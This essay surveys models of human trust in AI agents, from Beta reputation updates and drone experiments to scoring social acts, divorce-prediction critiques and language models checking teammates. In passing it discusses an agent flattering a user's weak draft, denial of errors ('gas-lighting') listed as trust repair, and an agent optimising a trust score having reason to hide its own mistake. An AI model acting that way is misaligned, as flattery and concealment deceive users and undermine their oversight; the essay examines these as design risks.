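For an agent that is right 90% of the time, with weights of 10 and 20, Ana's trust settles at 9/(9 + 2), or about 0.82. The agent's odds of success are 9 to 1, and because each failure counts twice as much as a success, the odds implied by her trust are half that, 4.5 to 1. Her first impression affects how long she takes to reach this level, but not the level itself.

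If w_s and w_f were equal, long-run trust would be exactly 0.9, matching the agent's 90% success rate. The lower value of 0.82 doesn't necessarily mean that the person undertrusts the agent, because trust ratings and success rates are different measures. In the experiment that Guo and Yang used, participants rated the machines' reliability and their own trust separately.

Counting failures double may also be sensible if they do more harm than successes do good. Suppose Ana needs ten minutes to check a reconciliation, and an error she misses takes up two hours of her time later. If one reconciliation in ten is wrong, she loses 12 minutes on average by skipping the check, so she is right to keep checking even though the agent is correct 90% of the time. The model does not include the time spent checking or the harm from missed errors, so it can't be used on its own to judge whether her trust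 is too low.

The gap is larger for mediocre agents. With the same weights, trust would settle at 0.43 for an agent that is right 60% of the time and at 0.98 for one that is right 99% of the time. These figures also depend heavily on the person. With weights of 20 and 50, which Guo and Yang use in an illustration, trust in the agent that is right 90% of the time would settle at 0.78.

The derivation assumes that the agent's reliability never changes, which Guo and Yang acknowledge as a limitation. This matters a good deal for software that gets regular updates. Suppose that after the 100 tasks in the table, an update leaves Ana's agent right only half the time. The estimate would now settle at 0.33 in the long run, but it would need about 150 more tasks to fall from 0.80 to 0.50, and Ana would surely notice the change sooner.

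### The drone test

Guo and Yang tested the model on data from Yang and colleagues' 2017 study of trust over time. The data covered 39 people, who each did 100 trials in about an hour. They steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in the drones' images, and could see only one of the two tasks at a time. The drones gave automatic alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants rated their trust after every trial.

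To forecast one person's trust, the model first estimated typical starting values and weights from the other 38 people's data. It then adjusted these estimates to the new person, using that person's ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. Between ratings, it used only the drones' successes and failures. Guo and Yang repeated this for each of the 39 people. For most of them, failures had a larger fitted weight than successes.

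The Beta model's average error was 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale, against 0.101 for ARMAV and 0.139 for OPTIMo. To compare the models on the same input, Guo and Yang gave them only the drones' performance history. This put OPTIMo at a disadvantage, because it was designed to also use takeovers and other behaviour. The result shows that the Beta model estimates trust better from a log of successes and failures, but not that it would beat the full OPTIMo where people can take over.

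Guo and Yang also did not compare their model with the simplest forecast, repeating the person's last rating. Most participants' trust varied at first and then levelled off, so that forecast might have been quite accurate in the later trials.

Less frequent ratings made the model less accurate. Its error was 0.059 with a rating every two trials, 0.064 with one every five, 0.072 with one every ten and 0.085 with one every 25. Collecting ratings from the first 40 trials instead of the first ten helped less, reducing the error from 0.072 to 0.068. This suggests that, for an agent at work, occasional short questions are more useful than a long questionnaire in the first week.

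The model did not fit every participant. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types by clustering, which groups people with similar scores. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the drones' performance until it settled, as the model predicts. "Oscillators" reported trust that rose and fell throughout. "Disbelievers" reported low trust whatever the drones did, and four people almost always gave very low ratings.

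These types are partly a product of the method, because one of the two scores used to sort people was how badly the model predicted their ratings. A "Bayesian decision maker" is therefore partly defined as someone the model fits. The types are still useful because they show how the model could fail for some people. If Ana were an oscillator, the model's uncertainty would keep shrinking around a trust level that she never settled at. If she were a disbeliever, no run of successes would win her over, and an agent that kept trying to earn her trust would probably waste her time.

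### Updates within a task and trust from teammates

The Beta model updates its trust estimate only when a task ends, but a person who watches a robot arm swing towards an obstacle may lose trust well before that. Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues therefore updated α and β at each of the 20 steps of a task in which a robot arm carried a tile past an obstacle (*Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, 2024).

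This requires a score for every step. A person first demonstrated the task by moving the arm by hand. From these demonstrations, the system learned a reward between −1 and 1 that measured how closely each movement matched what the person would have done. Each step increased α if its reward was above a threshold and β otherwise, by an amount that depended on the reward. The model also gave less weight to older steps.

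The only participant was a 25-year-old man who had worked with robots. Dagdanov and colleagues compared the forecasts of their new version of the Beta model with those of the original over five runs. The original was more accurate in the first two, with errors of 5.6 and 0.1 percentage points, against 9.3 and 0.9 for the new version. The new version was much more accurate in the last three, with errors of 8.9, 3.5 and 0.2 points, while the original was off by 18 or 19 points each time.

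The participant rated his trust only at the end of each run, so the estimates within a run could not be checked. In the first run, for example, the estimate fell from 16% to below 10% and then climbed to 21%. Frequent updates also make the model overconfident. Twenty steps narrow the curve much as twenty separate tasks would, though a person probably learns less from watching one tile move across a table than from watching twenty tiles.

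People also form opinions of machines they have never used. If Ana's colleague Ben says that the agent is excellent, she may trust it more before she has tried it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, extended the Beta model to cover this second-hand experience. When Ana works with the agent herself, the model updates as before. When Ben tells her how much he trusts the agent, the model multiplies the size of the difference between his trust and hers by how much she trusts Ben and by a weight for second-hand experience. It adds the result to α if his trust is higher than hers, or to β if it is lower.

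Suppose Ana's α is 60 and her β is 40, so her trust in the agent is 0.6. Ben reports 0.9, she trusts Ben at 0.8, and the weight is 10. The model multiplies the weight by her trust in Ben and by the 0.3 difference between their ratings, then adds the result, 2.4, to α. Her trust rises to about 0.61. If Ben had also reported 0.6, nothing would change, even if he had used the agent for years. This seems wrong, because agreement from an experienced colleague should at least make Ana surer of her opinion.

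In the experiment, 15 pairs of people looked for threats with two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, and the two people then exchanged trust ratings. The model's error in estimating trust was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. A version of the model without second-hand experience had errors of 0.085 and 0.107.

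These errors come from the same ratings used to fit the models, unlike those in the earlier drone test, which came from forecasts. The fuller model has two extra weights for each person and drone, which would help it fit better even if second-hand experience mattered little. The size of the improvement suggests that second-hand experience does matter, but the procedure also encouraged people to rely on it, because they saw their partner's score and then rated the drone that the partner had just used. Guo and colleagues also assume that teammates report their trust truthfully, but in an office, Ben might praise the agent because he persuaded the firm to buy it.

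### Trust in language-model assistants

In a drone experiment, the experimenter knows whether each alert was right and shows the participant immediately. Users of a language model often find out late, or never, whether an answer was right. Research on these users also relies largely on one-off ratings. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025) asked university students to rate their trust on a five-point scale and found that most reported moderate to strong trust. Students' understanding of language models significantly predicted their ratings, but their familiarity with the models did not. Results like these could help set the starting values of a Beta model for a new user, but not the weights, because they don't show how a rating changes after a good or bad answer.

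In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model, had affected their trust. Of these, 49% said that their trust was unchanged, 20% that it had fallen slightly and 31% that it had fallen a lot. People were recalling past changes, so the percentages can't be used to set w_f, but they suggest that w_f would vary a great deal from person to person.

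Several answers do not fit the Beta model. The model assumes that the user sees every failure, yet 14% of the people who used language models were unsure whether they had ever met a hallucination. Ryser and colleagues also cite a global survey in which 66% of employees relied on a model's output without checking its accuracy. If Ana never notices an error, her trust will not fall. An agent that detected the error and logged a failure would then underestimate her trust when she most needs a warning.

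Some people lost trust without any new failure. One participant, after seeing the survey's example of a hallucination, wrote that every answer AI had ever given now made them feel insecure. In the Beta model, a past success stays in α permanently, but this person seems to have started doubting all their past successes at once.

Other participants' trust varied with the situation. One trusted the information completely when a mistake would be harmless, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. An agent could keep a separate α and β for low-stakes and high-stakes work, but it would then have fewer tasks from which to estimate each pair.

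Another approach is to have a language model read a conversation and judge the trust in it. *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025), a pilot study, gave a model five successive conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. In the second, for instance, the student has done what the professor asked at their previous meeting. After each conversation, the study asked the model about the two people's goals, how much each trusted the other, and how one could earn more of the other's trust. The model judged trust from their willingness, competence and security, so nobody had to score a task as a success or a failure.

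An agent could apply the same questions to its own conversations with Ana and might detect doubt that wouldn't appear in a log of outcomes, such as a polite "Are you sure?". But the pilot was about trust between two people, not a user's trust in an assistant. An agent using this method would still need to compare the model's judgements with users' own ratings, as the drone studies did with their forecasts.

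### Limits of a record of successes and failures

The basic Beta model scores every task as right or wrong. A reconciliation that is £1 out adds as much to β as one that is £100,000 out, and a missed threat counts the same as a false alarm. But people seem to distinguish between failures. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* cites evidence that operators judge automation more harshly when it fails at an easy task than at a difficult one. Scores can be graded, as when Guo and colleagues used the share of ten decisions that a drone got right, but a share leaves out how serious or excusable each mistake was.

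The Beta model also requires each task's result as soon as the task ends. Suppose that in June, when her estimated trust is 0.80 (the second row of the table), Ana discovers that the agent has used the wrong exchange rate in twelve weekly reconciliations, all of which it had logged as successes. The estimate falls to 0.79 if the agent records the discovery as one failure, and to 0.64 if it changes the twelve successes to failures. The drone experiments can't show which estimate is closer to how Ana would react, because their participants learned the result of each trial immediately. The experiments also lasted about an hour, and nobody has shown that weights fitted over that time hold for a partnership that lasts months.

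Finally, nearly all these models estimate trust only from how well the machine did its task. When the agent posted Ana's mistakes in a public channel, it neither succeeded nor failed at a reconciliation, so the post would change neither α nor β. OPTIMo might detect the effect indirectly if Ana began to overrule the agent more often, but it would record this as doubt about the agent's competence. Xu excluded other explanations from the start by asking participants to set aside any thoughts about the robot's intentions when they rated their trust.

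## Why social acts are hard to score

A balance of relationship equity should include acts such as the public post about Ana's mistakes, but someone must first decide whether the post counts as one act, whether it was bad, and how bad. Ana cannot check those judgments against a record the way she can check a reconciliation against a bank statement. De Visser and colleagues do not specify who assesses the acts or on what scale.

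### Ten events scored three ways

Suppose Leila, an analyst at a chain of garden centres, has an agent that helps her forecast sales. The table lists ten things the agent did in one week and gives each one three invented scores of +1, 0 or −1. The first score is how Leila felt at the time, the second is the effect on the work, and the third is how she would rate the act months later if she knew everything that had happened.

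| What the agent did | Feeling at the time | Effect on the work | Later view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Forecast the bank holiday sales correctly | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2. Delivered a report three hours late, so Leila missed her slot in a meeting | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3. Apologised for the delay | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 4. Told Leila, correctly, that her growth figure was wrong | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 5. Praised a weak draft, which her director later sent back | +1 | −1 | −1 |
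| 6. Refused to hide an old forecasting error from the director, who then delayed Leila's budget | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 7. Counted one shop's sales twice, which nobody noticed | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 8. Asked about her holiday | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9. Wrote a script that she had wanted to learn to write herself | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| 10. Answered eight routine questions promptly | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| **Total** | **+3** | **0** | **+1** |

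The agent had a good week judged by Leila's feelings, but its good and bad acts cancelled out when judged by the work. Her feelings and her later view differed on four of the ten events, with one positive and the other negative: the correction, the praise, the refusal and the script.

The best column to use depends on what the agent has to estimate. To predict whether Leila will be curt tomorrow, it probably needs the scores based on her feelings. But those scores are high for any act that makes her comfortable. De Visser and colleagues list "gas-lighting", which they describe as stating that no error occurred, as a trust repair method alongside apologies and explanations. If the agent made an error and Leila believed its denial, a score based on her feelings would count the denial as a good act.

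Scoring the agent by its effect on the work looks more objective, but it penalizes the agent for refusing to hide the error, because its honesty led the director to delay Leila's budget. Scoring it by Leila's later view is fairer here, but the agent can't observe that view in time to use it, so it would have to predict what she would think if she knew about the double-counted shop. Hindsight can distort this score too. If the director had happened to like the weak draft, Leila might never have regretted the praise, although it would have been just as misleading.

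The totals also depend on how the agent divides the week into acts. Event 10 combines eight answers. If each counted separately, the totals would rise from +3, 0 and +1 to +10, +7 and +8, and the routine answers would outweigh everything else. Scoring the late report and the apology as a single episode worth −1 would lower the first total to +2 and the third to 0.

Giving every act the same weight is another choice, and it makes a polite question about a holiday count as much as a correct forecast. If bad acts counted double, the totals would be 0, −4 and −3, so a week that had looked good or neutral would look neutral or bad.

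Leila's director would score the week differently again. The agent's refusal to hide the error annoyed Leila at first, but the director would probably have welcomed it immediately. Leila's own scores would also change over time. She liked the praise on Monday but not on Thursday, when the draft came back. If she also learned about the double-counted shop, rescoring those two events would take the first total from +3 to 0, even though the agent had done nothing new.

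The unnoticed mistake is especially difficult because people can't score an event they don't know about. De Visser and colleagues recommend trust dampening after a machine makes a mistake that its users have missed, which assumes that the machine has detected it. If the agent found the error and told Leila, its admission would be an eleventh event. She might score it −1 at the time and +1 later, so an agent optimised for this week's score would have a reason not to tell her.

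### How Gottman's group scored couples

Psychologists who study couples face the same choices, and relationship equity borrows from their work. For a study published in 1998, John Gottman's group filmed newlyweds discussing a contentious topic for 15 minutes and coded the tapes. According to Slate's *Can you really predict the success of a marriage in 15 minutes* (2010), the coding covered facial expressions, tone of voice and body language as well as what people said.

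Even with all this information, it was not obvious whether an act was positive or negative. Gottman noted that people's lips often turn down when they are flirting, because they are trying not to smile, and that many upturned smiles go with negative feelings. De Visser and colleagues class embarrassment as a positive expression, citing evidence that it helps trust to form. An agent that sees only text has much less information, so if Leila replies "Fine.", it may not be able to tell whether she is content, busy or furious.

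Gottman's coders also had no stake in the marriages. An agent that scores its own dealings with Leila is one of the two parties, and it may misjudge its own conduct, as a spouse can.

Gottman's best-known result is that successful marriages have about five positive acts for each negative one, while marriages heading for dissolution have about one for each (Fredrickson, 2013, *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*). These ratios are typical of groups of couples under a particular coding scheme, and don't show that a couple at three to one will split up. They also don't show that extra compliments would save a marriage, since a low ratio could be a symptom of trouble as well as a cause.

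The ratio would be a poor target for an agent because it depends heavily on what counts as an act. Leila felt at the time that six acts in her week were good and three were bad, a ratio of 2. If the eight routine answers counted separately, there would be 13 good acts and the ratio would be 4.3. A designer could move the agent most of the way to five to one just by counting acts differently.

### Predicting divorce from the scores

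Gottman became famous for claiming to predict divorce from these codes, with 83% accuracy in the 1998 study. But as Slate explains, the researchers already knew which of the 57 couples had divorced when they produced the equation. They gave a computer the outcomes along with the coded behaviour, and it found the formula that best separated the divorced, unhappy and happy couples. The 83% figure is therefore not strong evidence that scores from a short conversation can forecast how a relationship will go.

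A formula made this way will usually look more accurate than it is. With many coded behaviours and only 57 couples, some behaviours will correlate with divorce by chance, and the formula will include them. Cross-validation checks for this by testing the finished formula on couples whose data were not used to build it. In *The Hazards of Predicting Divorce Without Crossvalidation*, Heyman and Slep (2001) examined 15 divorce prediction models and questioned their validity on these grounds. They also built their own model and found that it performed poorly when cross-validated.

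Accuracy figures can also mislead when the outcome is uncommon. Slate gives an example in which 160 of 1,000 couples divorce within six years and a formula misclassifies 20% of the couples in each group. The formula predicts divorce for 128 of the couples who divorce and 168 of the 840 who stay married, so only 43% of its 296 divorce predictions are correct.

The problem would be worse for an agent, because serious fallings-out at work are rarer than divorces. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 weeks end in one, and the agent's formula has the same error rates. It would give 16 correct warnings and 196 false ones, so only about one warning in 13 would be right. An agent that apologised or changed its behaviour after every warning would mostly do so when no falling-out was coming.

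The Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ* accepts that the first of seven studies looked for patterns after the outcomes were known, but says that in the other six Gottman predicted who would divorce and then followed the couples. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a prediction. Researchers can choose in advance which behaviours matter but still fit the weights in their formula after they know the outcomes. A forecast can fail only if those weights are fixed beforehand. The review *The Premarital Communication Roots of Marital Distress and Divorce* cites Heyman and Slep and concludes that none of the studies it discusses predicted outcomes before they were known.

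Some findings might still help with scoring, although they are not all consistent. The same review reports that negative behaviour raises the risk of later trouble more than positive behaviour lowers it, which supports giving bad acts more weight. But Dean's *The Weirdest Sign A Couple Will Divorce* quotes a 2001 study by Huston and colleagues that found little support for the idea that growing negativity early in marriage leads to failure. The study found that fading love and affection were better signs of failure.

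A log of acts could easily miss fading affection, because it has no entry for a thank-you that was never given. The agent would have to compare rates over time. If Leila thanked it six times in March and once in June, no single act in June would show the change.

Positive acts do not always count as credit either. *A two-factor model for predicting when a couple will divorce* (2002) used data on 79 couples, of whom 21 divorced within 14 years. Among the divorced couples, those with the most volatile emotion, both positive and negative, had the shortest marriages, and those with a neutral style stayed married longer. *Predicting Which Marriages Will Fail* (Joseph, 2002) reports that different patterns were linked to divorce at different stages of marriage. The two-factor paper has a small sample and calls its model post hoc, so these findings are a reason to doubt fixed scores rather than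 a formula to copy.

### The rise and fall of the positivity ratio

Fredrickson and Losada's 2005 paper, which de Visser and colleagues cite for the importance of the ratio in teams, claimed that people flourish when their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish when it is outside that range. The lower limit was supposed to apply to individuals, couples and groups of any size. If this were true, an agent's designer would have an exact target.

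Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, traced the numbers back to an experiment by Losada. Observers behind one-way mirrors watched 60 business teams of eight people and coded what the team members said in three ways: positive or negative, about themselves or others, and asking or arguing. Losada never made clear whether the observers coded each remark in all three ways or in only one.

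Losada next counted the strong statistical links between team members' behaviour, but did not define exactly what a link was. The best teams averaged 32, the middle ones 22 and the worst 18. He put these counts into the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of how a heated fluid circulates, as the parameter for how strongly the fluid tends to circulate. He set the other two constants to values that Lorenz had chosen only as an illustration. The critical ratios in the later papers were derived from this model and would have differed with other constants.

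The equations were also a bad fit for conversation. They describe quantities that change smoothly, at rates that depend only on their present values. But remarks come one at a time, and people in a meeting remember what someone said ten minutes ago. Brown and colleagues found no data in Losada's papers showing that the teams' behaviour followed the equations.

Fredrickson and Losada also offered evidence from students who reported their emotions every day for 28 days. In one sample, the average ratio was 3.2 for students who were flourishing and 2.3 for the rest. These averages lie on either side of 2.9, but that doesn't show that anything special happens at 2.9. Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2014), in *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking*, estimated from the published statistics that about 36% of the students who were not flourishing had ratios above 2.9013. They couldn't check this directly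 because the raw data were no longer available.

In her reply to the critique, Fredrickson stopped defending the mathematical model but kept a weaker claim, that a higher ratio is better within bounds. One of her examples is a study of 595 retail employees in Portugal, in which supervisor-rated creativity peaked at a ratio of about 3.6 and then declined.

Brown and colleagues replied that most of this curve comes from using a ratio. A ratio can grow without limit, but a creativity score stops at 5, so the line relating them has to flatten somewhere. When they instead used the share of emotions that were positive, the relationship was nearly straight. For example, when the ratio rises from 3 to 9, the share rises only from 75% to 90%.

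The threshold also fails outside student samples. Fredrickson cites a study of 239 adults in which even the middle-aged and older people with the poorest mental health had ratios of about 3 or more. Brown and colleagues note that mental health in this study kept improving up to the highest average ratio, 26.7 among older adults. They suggest that the relationship could even reverse in some settings, such as a civil war, where cheerfulness might be dangerous.

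People who report a higher ratio of positive to negative emotion still tend to report better mental health, but the correlation is modest and there is no evidence of a tipping point. The evidence that bad experiences weigh more than good ones also holds. Fredrickson cites research by Larsen and Prizmic in which negative feelings counted about three times as much as positive ones in predicting overall well-being.

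Even that factor of three may not apply to an agent. It concerns one person's feelings from all causes, while relationship equity concerns acts between two parties. If Leila had a miserable month because of a bereavement, the agent would be wrong to record it as a month of its own bad acts.

### How context and observer change the sign

Research on marriage suggests that a designer could not score social acts from a fixed table of good and bad ones, because the same act can go with different outcomes in different groups. Florida Tech summarises a study of 373 newlyweds, about half of them Black and half White, that began in 1986. Withdrawing from conflicts in the first year generally predicted more divorce over the next 16 years, but keeping quiet during conflicts went with less divorce among Black couples but not among White couples.

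A coder who always scored silence as −1 would therefore have misjudged some of these marriages. The agent should not adjust its scores to a partner's race, since a group average is weak evidence about one person. It could learn more by observing what happened after the partner's previous silences, or by asking the partner.

The observer's position also matters. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions the adviser missed an invalid course, then either found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or received an automatic alert from the assistant. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

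All the versions would get the same score if judged by outcome, but the students had less trust in an adviser who had missed the error and were less willing to use that adviser again. The AI assistant gained no corresponding trust for catching the error. It made no significant difference whether the adviser called on the assistant or the assistant stepped in automatically.

This result suggests that people who benefit when an agent catches a mistake may give it no credit for doing so, although a designer might expect them to. There are other possible explanations. The assistant was never wrong, so the students had little reason to rate its versions differently. Each student also took part only once, for about 17 minutes, and the study was too small to rule out modest effects.

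The experiment also does not show that being corrected by an AI harms an adviser more than other ways of discovering the mistake. Advisers also lost trust when they found the error themselves, and the average loss was largest in that version, although the differences were not significant. Kim and colleagues did not study how an adviser feels about being corrected, which is Leila's position in event 4. She might resent the agent for correcting her even if her director never gives it credit for the correction.

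The students who saw an error also varied more in their ratings of the adviser. Some may have thought the adviser was careless, and others that the adviser was careful because they corrected the mistake. A single score for "corrected mistake" would be wrong for many of these students, even if it matched the average.

### Scoring an act against the alternatives

Social acts are hard to score partly because people judge intentions as well as effects. Leila, for example, would have less reason to mind the late report if the agent had received the sales data late.

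Gal and Pfeffer (2007), in *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation*, found a way to include this in a score. They studied pairs of people playing a game in which each player needs coloured chips to cross a board. One player proposes an exchange of chips, the other accepts or refuses, and they swap roles in the next round. Each player has a running score called merit, which starts at zero and reflects how kindly they seem to have treated the other:

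new merit = old merit + (benefit to the other player − benefit to them from a fair deal) / (largest possible benefit − smallest possible benefit)

The fair deal maximises the product of the two players' benefits, a standard solution in bargaining theory. Suppose a player can offer the other anything from 0 to 100 points, and the fair deal gives 60. An offer of 30 changes merit by (30 − 60)/100, or −0.3. If the range in another round is 0 to 40 and the fair deal gives 25, the same offer changes merit by (30 − 25)/40, or about +0.13. The offer is ungenerous in the first round and slightly generous in the second because the player making it had different options.

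Gal and Pfeffer collected 287 games from ten people and found that generous offers tended to bring generous offers in return. A model that included both merit and the future consequences of an offer predicted people's choices better than models with only one or neither. This is some of the best evidence that a running score of social acts, such as merit, can be useful, though the games were between people.

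Scoring was unusually easy in the game because benefits came in points, both players could see the whole board, and the model assumed that they agreed on each other's merit. Outside the game, nobody knows the largest possible benefit of an apology, and Leila and the agent may disagree about what a fair deal is. But an agent could still compare the benefit of an act with the most that was possible. Before scoring a late report, for example, it could estimate how early the report could have been ready.

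### Language models as scorers

A language model could score acts much more cheaply than trained coders. It could read each exchange, rate it as positive or negative and how strongly so, and explain the rating. The pilot study of a professor and a prospective student used a model similarly, but to assess trust between the two people rather than the value of each act.

Any test of such a scorer should compare it with people, but the percentage of agreement alone can hide serious faults. Suppose Leila scores 100 of the agent's acts and calls 80 good and 20 bad. A language model scores the same acts, but it calls ten of the good ones bad and ten of the bad ones good. It agrees with her 80% of the time, and its total of +60 is the same as hers. Yet it has missed half of the acts she disliked, which are the ones the agent most needs to detect.

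A model that called every act good would also agree with Leila 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The earlier model scores about 0.38, and the one that calls every act good scores 0.

A model's score also depends on whose judgement it is compared with. Strangers who read the praise in event 5 without seeing the weak draft would probably call it kind, and a model could match all their judgements and still be wrong about Leila's later view. A useful test would compare the model separately with the partner's feelings at the time and with her opinion some months later, because it could match one closely without matching the other.

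Consistent errors distort a running total more than random ones, which partly cancel out over hundreds of acts. If the model scores each compliment half a point too high, 200 compliments will make the total 100 points too high. This is a particular worry if the same model writes and scores the compliments, since a sycophantic model might also score flattery too generously.

### Scoring anyway, and what to store

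An agent that keeps no scores still has to decide whether to correct Leila in public, apologise for a delay or tell her that her draft is weak. Each choice depends on a guess about how she will take it. Recording the guess as a score at least lets someone check it. Leila could see the entry "praised draft, +1" and tell the agent that she would rather have known about the problems.

Rough scores can also be good enough for some purposes. If Leila consistently reacts worse to public corrections than to private ones, the agent should probably correct her in private. It can learn this without calculating a total score or knowing whether a public correction is worth −1 or −3.

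The agent could also store separate scores for Leila's apparent feelings, the effect on the work and her predicted later view of each act, as in the table. It could then use her feelings to decide how to word a message and her likely later view to decide whether to send it. It would still need a rule for cases where the two conflict, but the designer could see that rule and argue about it. If the agent stored only a single score, the conflict would be resolved in calculating that score, before anyone had noticed it.

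People's ratings of different qualities tend to move together, so adding dimensions would not necessarily make the scores more informative. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, students who saw the adviser miss an error gave lower ratings for integrity and benevolence as well as expertise, although the adviser had done nothing dishonest or unkind. If an agent asked Leila to rate its ability and its goodwill separately, she might give much the same answer twice, and each extra question takes up her time.

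The agent should record each act with its date, who saw it, what each party knew at the time and what else each party could have done. When someone finds the double-counted shop, the agent can then rescore that event and any later ones that depended on it. However, such a detailed record could harm Leila if her employer read it, because it would show when she was annoyed, what she got wrong and which error she asked the agent to hide. She should be able to see the record, correct it and have old entries deleted.

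## Order, memory and repair in a shared history

A dated record preserves the order of events, which makes no difference in most of the formulas described so far. In the Beta model, for example, if Ana's α and β start at 100 and 50 and the weights are again 10 and 20, five successes and five failures bring her estimated trust to 0.5 whatever order they occur in. Order doesn't affect a running total of good and bad acts either.

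### Early failures and late ones

The order of events does seem to matter to people. Medical Xpress' *Restoring trust harder when it is broken early in relationship* (2009) reports an experiment in which people dealt with a partner over many rounds. Some partners broke trust immediately, some broke it late and some never did. People whose partner broke trust immediately gave the lowest ratings, and still did after 20 further rounds of cooperation. If people simply forgot old events, the late breach should have damaged trust more because it was more recent. One of the researchers attributed the result to the damage an immediate breach does to the impression people form of their partner.

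People's initial expectations also matter. *When trust backfires* used the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People with low initial trust were more likely than people with high initial trust to keep cooperating after early defections, and they expressed less distrust. If the same holds for software, a firm that introduces an agent to its staff as nearly perfect may make the agent's first mistakes more damaging to trust.

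Both results come from games about cooperation, where a breach looks deliberate. An agent's first wrong reconciliation might look more like a normal problem with a new system, so an early error at work could have a weaker effect.

### Whether goodwill absorbs a failure

De Visser and colleagues expect a high balance of relationship equity to absorb some trust violations, but say even a small violation may unsettle a relationship whose balance is negative.

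The Beta model gives a different result for Ana's trust in the agent's work. The table shows how one failure affects four users' trust when the failure weight is 20.

| α | β | Trust before | Trust after one failure | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.667 | 0.588 | 0.078 |
| 50 | 100 | 0.333 | 0.294 | 0.039 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.800 | 0.571 | 0.229 |
| 1,000 | 250 | 0.800 | 0.787 | 0.013 |

The user with the good record in the top row loses twice as much trust as the user with the bad record in the row below. The loss equals current trust multiplied by w_f / (α + β + w_f). That fraction is 20/170 for both users, so each loses about 12% of their current trust, which is a larger amount for the user who had more. The last two rows have equal trust but very different losses, because a longer record makes α + β larger and the fraction smaller.

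The two views can both be true, because relationship equity is about goodwill and the Beta model is about confidence in performance. Ana could forgive a mistake completely and still check the next reconciliation more carefully. A smaller loss of trust can also have larger consequences if it makes a doubtful user give up on the agent.

Research on customers is harder to reconcile with the claim that goodwill buffers a failure. Grégoire, Tripp and Legoux (2014) tracked customers' grudges after they complained about a firm online. Among customers who had a strong relationship with the firm, the desire for revenge faded more slowly and avoidance of the firm grew faster. But these customers also responded better to any attempt at recovery, such as an apology with compensation.

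Evidence from couples suggests the opposite. *Trust and Biased Memory of Transgressions in Romantic Relationships* found that the more people trusted their partner, the more they later remembered the partner's wrongs as fewer, less severe and less consequential, even after controlling for what they had reported at the time. If Ana's memory works like this, a high balance would protect the agent by making its old offences seem smaller to her. An agent that stored her annoyance on the day would also overestimate how much she still minds.

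Blame could explain why a strong relationship sometimes reduces the damage from a failure and sometimes increases it. A person on friendly terms with an agent has reason to excuse a late report if the bank's data arrived late. The same person may feel betrayed if the report was late because the agent put another user's report first, since the friendship had led them to expect better. To test this, an experimenter could give people a good or bad history with an agent, expose everyone to the same failure, vary the stated cause, and measure trust and goodwill separately.

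### How AI agents check one another after a failure

The most detailed evidence on order comes from language models playing with other language models, so it concerns trust between AI agents, not people's trust in AI. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured that trust by how much a model would pay to check a teammate's work.

In Chen's game, four players try to escape from a room. Each player has one of four arithmetic puzzles, and the team escapes when someone submits a password containing all four answers. Players can see who has endorsed an answer to another puzzle, but not the answer itself. In each round a player can do one of three things:

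- pass
- pay one of its four coins to see another puzzle and solve it independently
- submit a password.

A correct password frees every surviving player, and a wrong one kills the player who submitted it. If nobody submits a password, the game eliminates a player at random. Players who escape score the coins they have left. Checking an answer therefore uses up coins and time, but trusting a wrong one can get a player killed.

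Three of the players were copies of the model under test. The fourth, D, followed a script that determined which games it would get wrong. The game never revealed D's errors, so the others had to infer them from conflicting endorsements or from the death of a player who had submitted a password.

Some models check a lot by habit, so the amount of checking alone is a weak measure of trust. Chen therefore compared each model, which kept a running summary of earlier games, with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally within a game but carried nothing over to the next. If the model with memory checked less than the memoryless version when D was reliable, Chen counted the difference as trust.

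The table gives the average number of checks per game. The last column covers only the games that D got right.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | D always right | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

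When D was reliable, the four more capable models cut their checking by about 60–85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut it less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly at all. These counts include checks on every teammate, so the drop reflects trust in the whole team as well as in D.

After D failed once, in the first game, four of the six models checked more than they did when D was always right. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking about as much as its memoryless version, even though D got the next ten games right. Chen describes the early failure as holding back trust in general, but Sonnet's checking rate did not change and Flash's was slightly lower.

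The models also differed in whom they checked. After the early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at D, compared with 7% for its memoryless version. Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 28% at D, compared with 3%. The two Claude models kept aiming about a quarter of their checks at D, so they treated teammates who had done nothing wrong with suspicion too.

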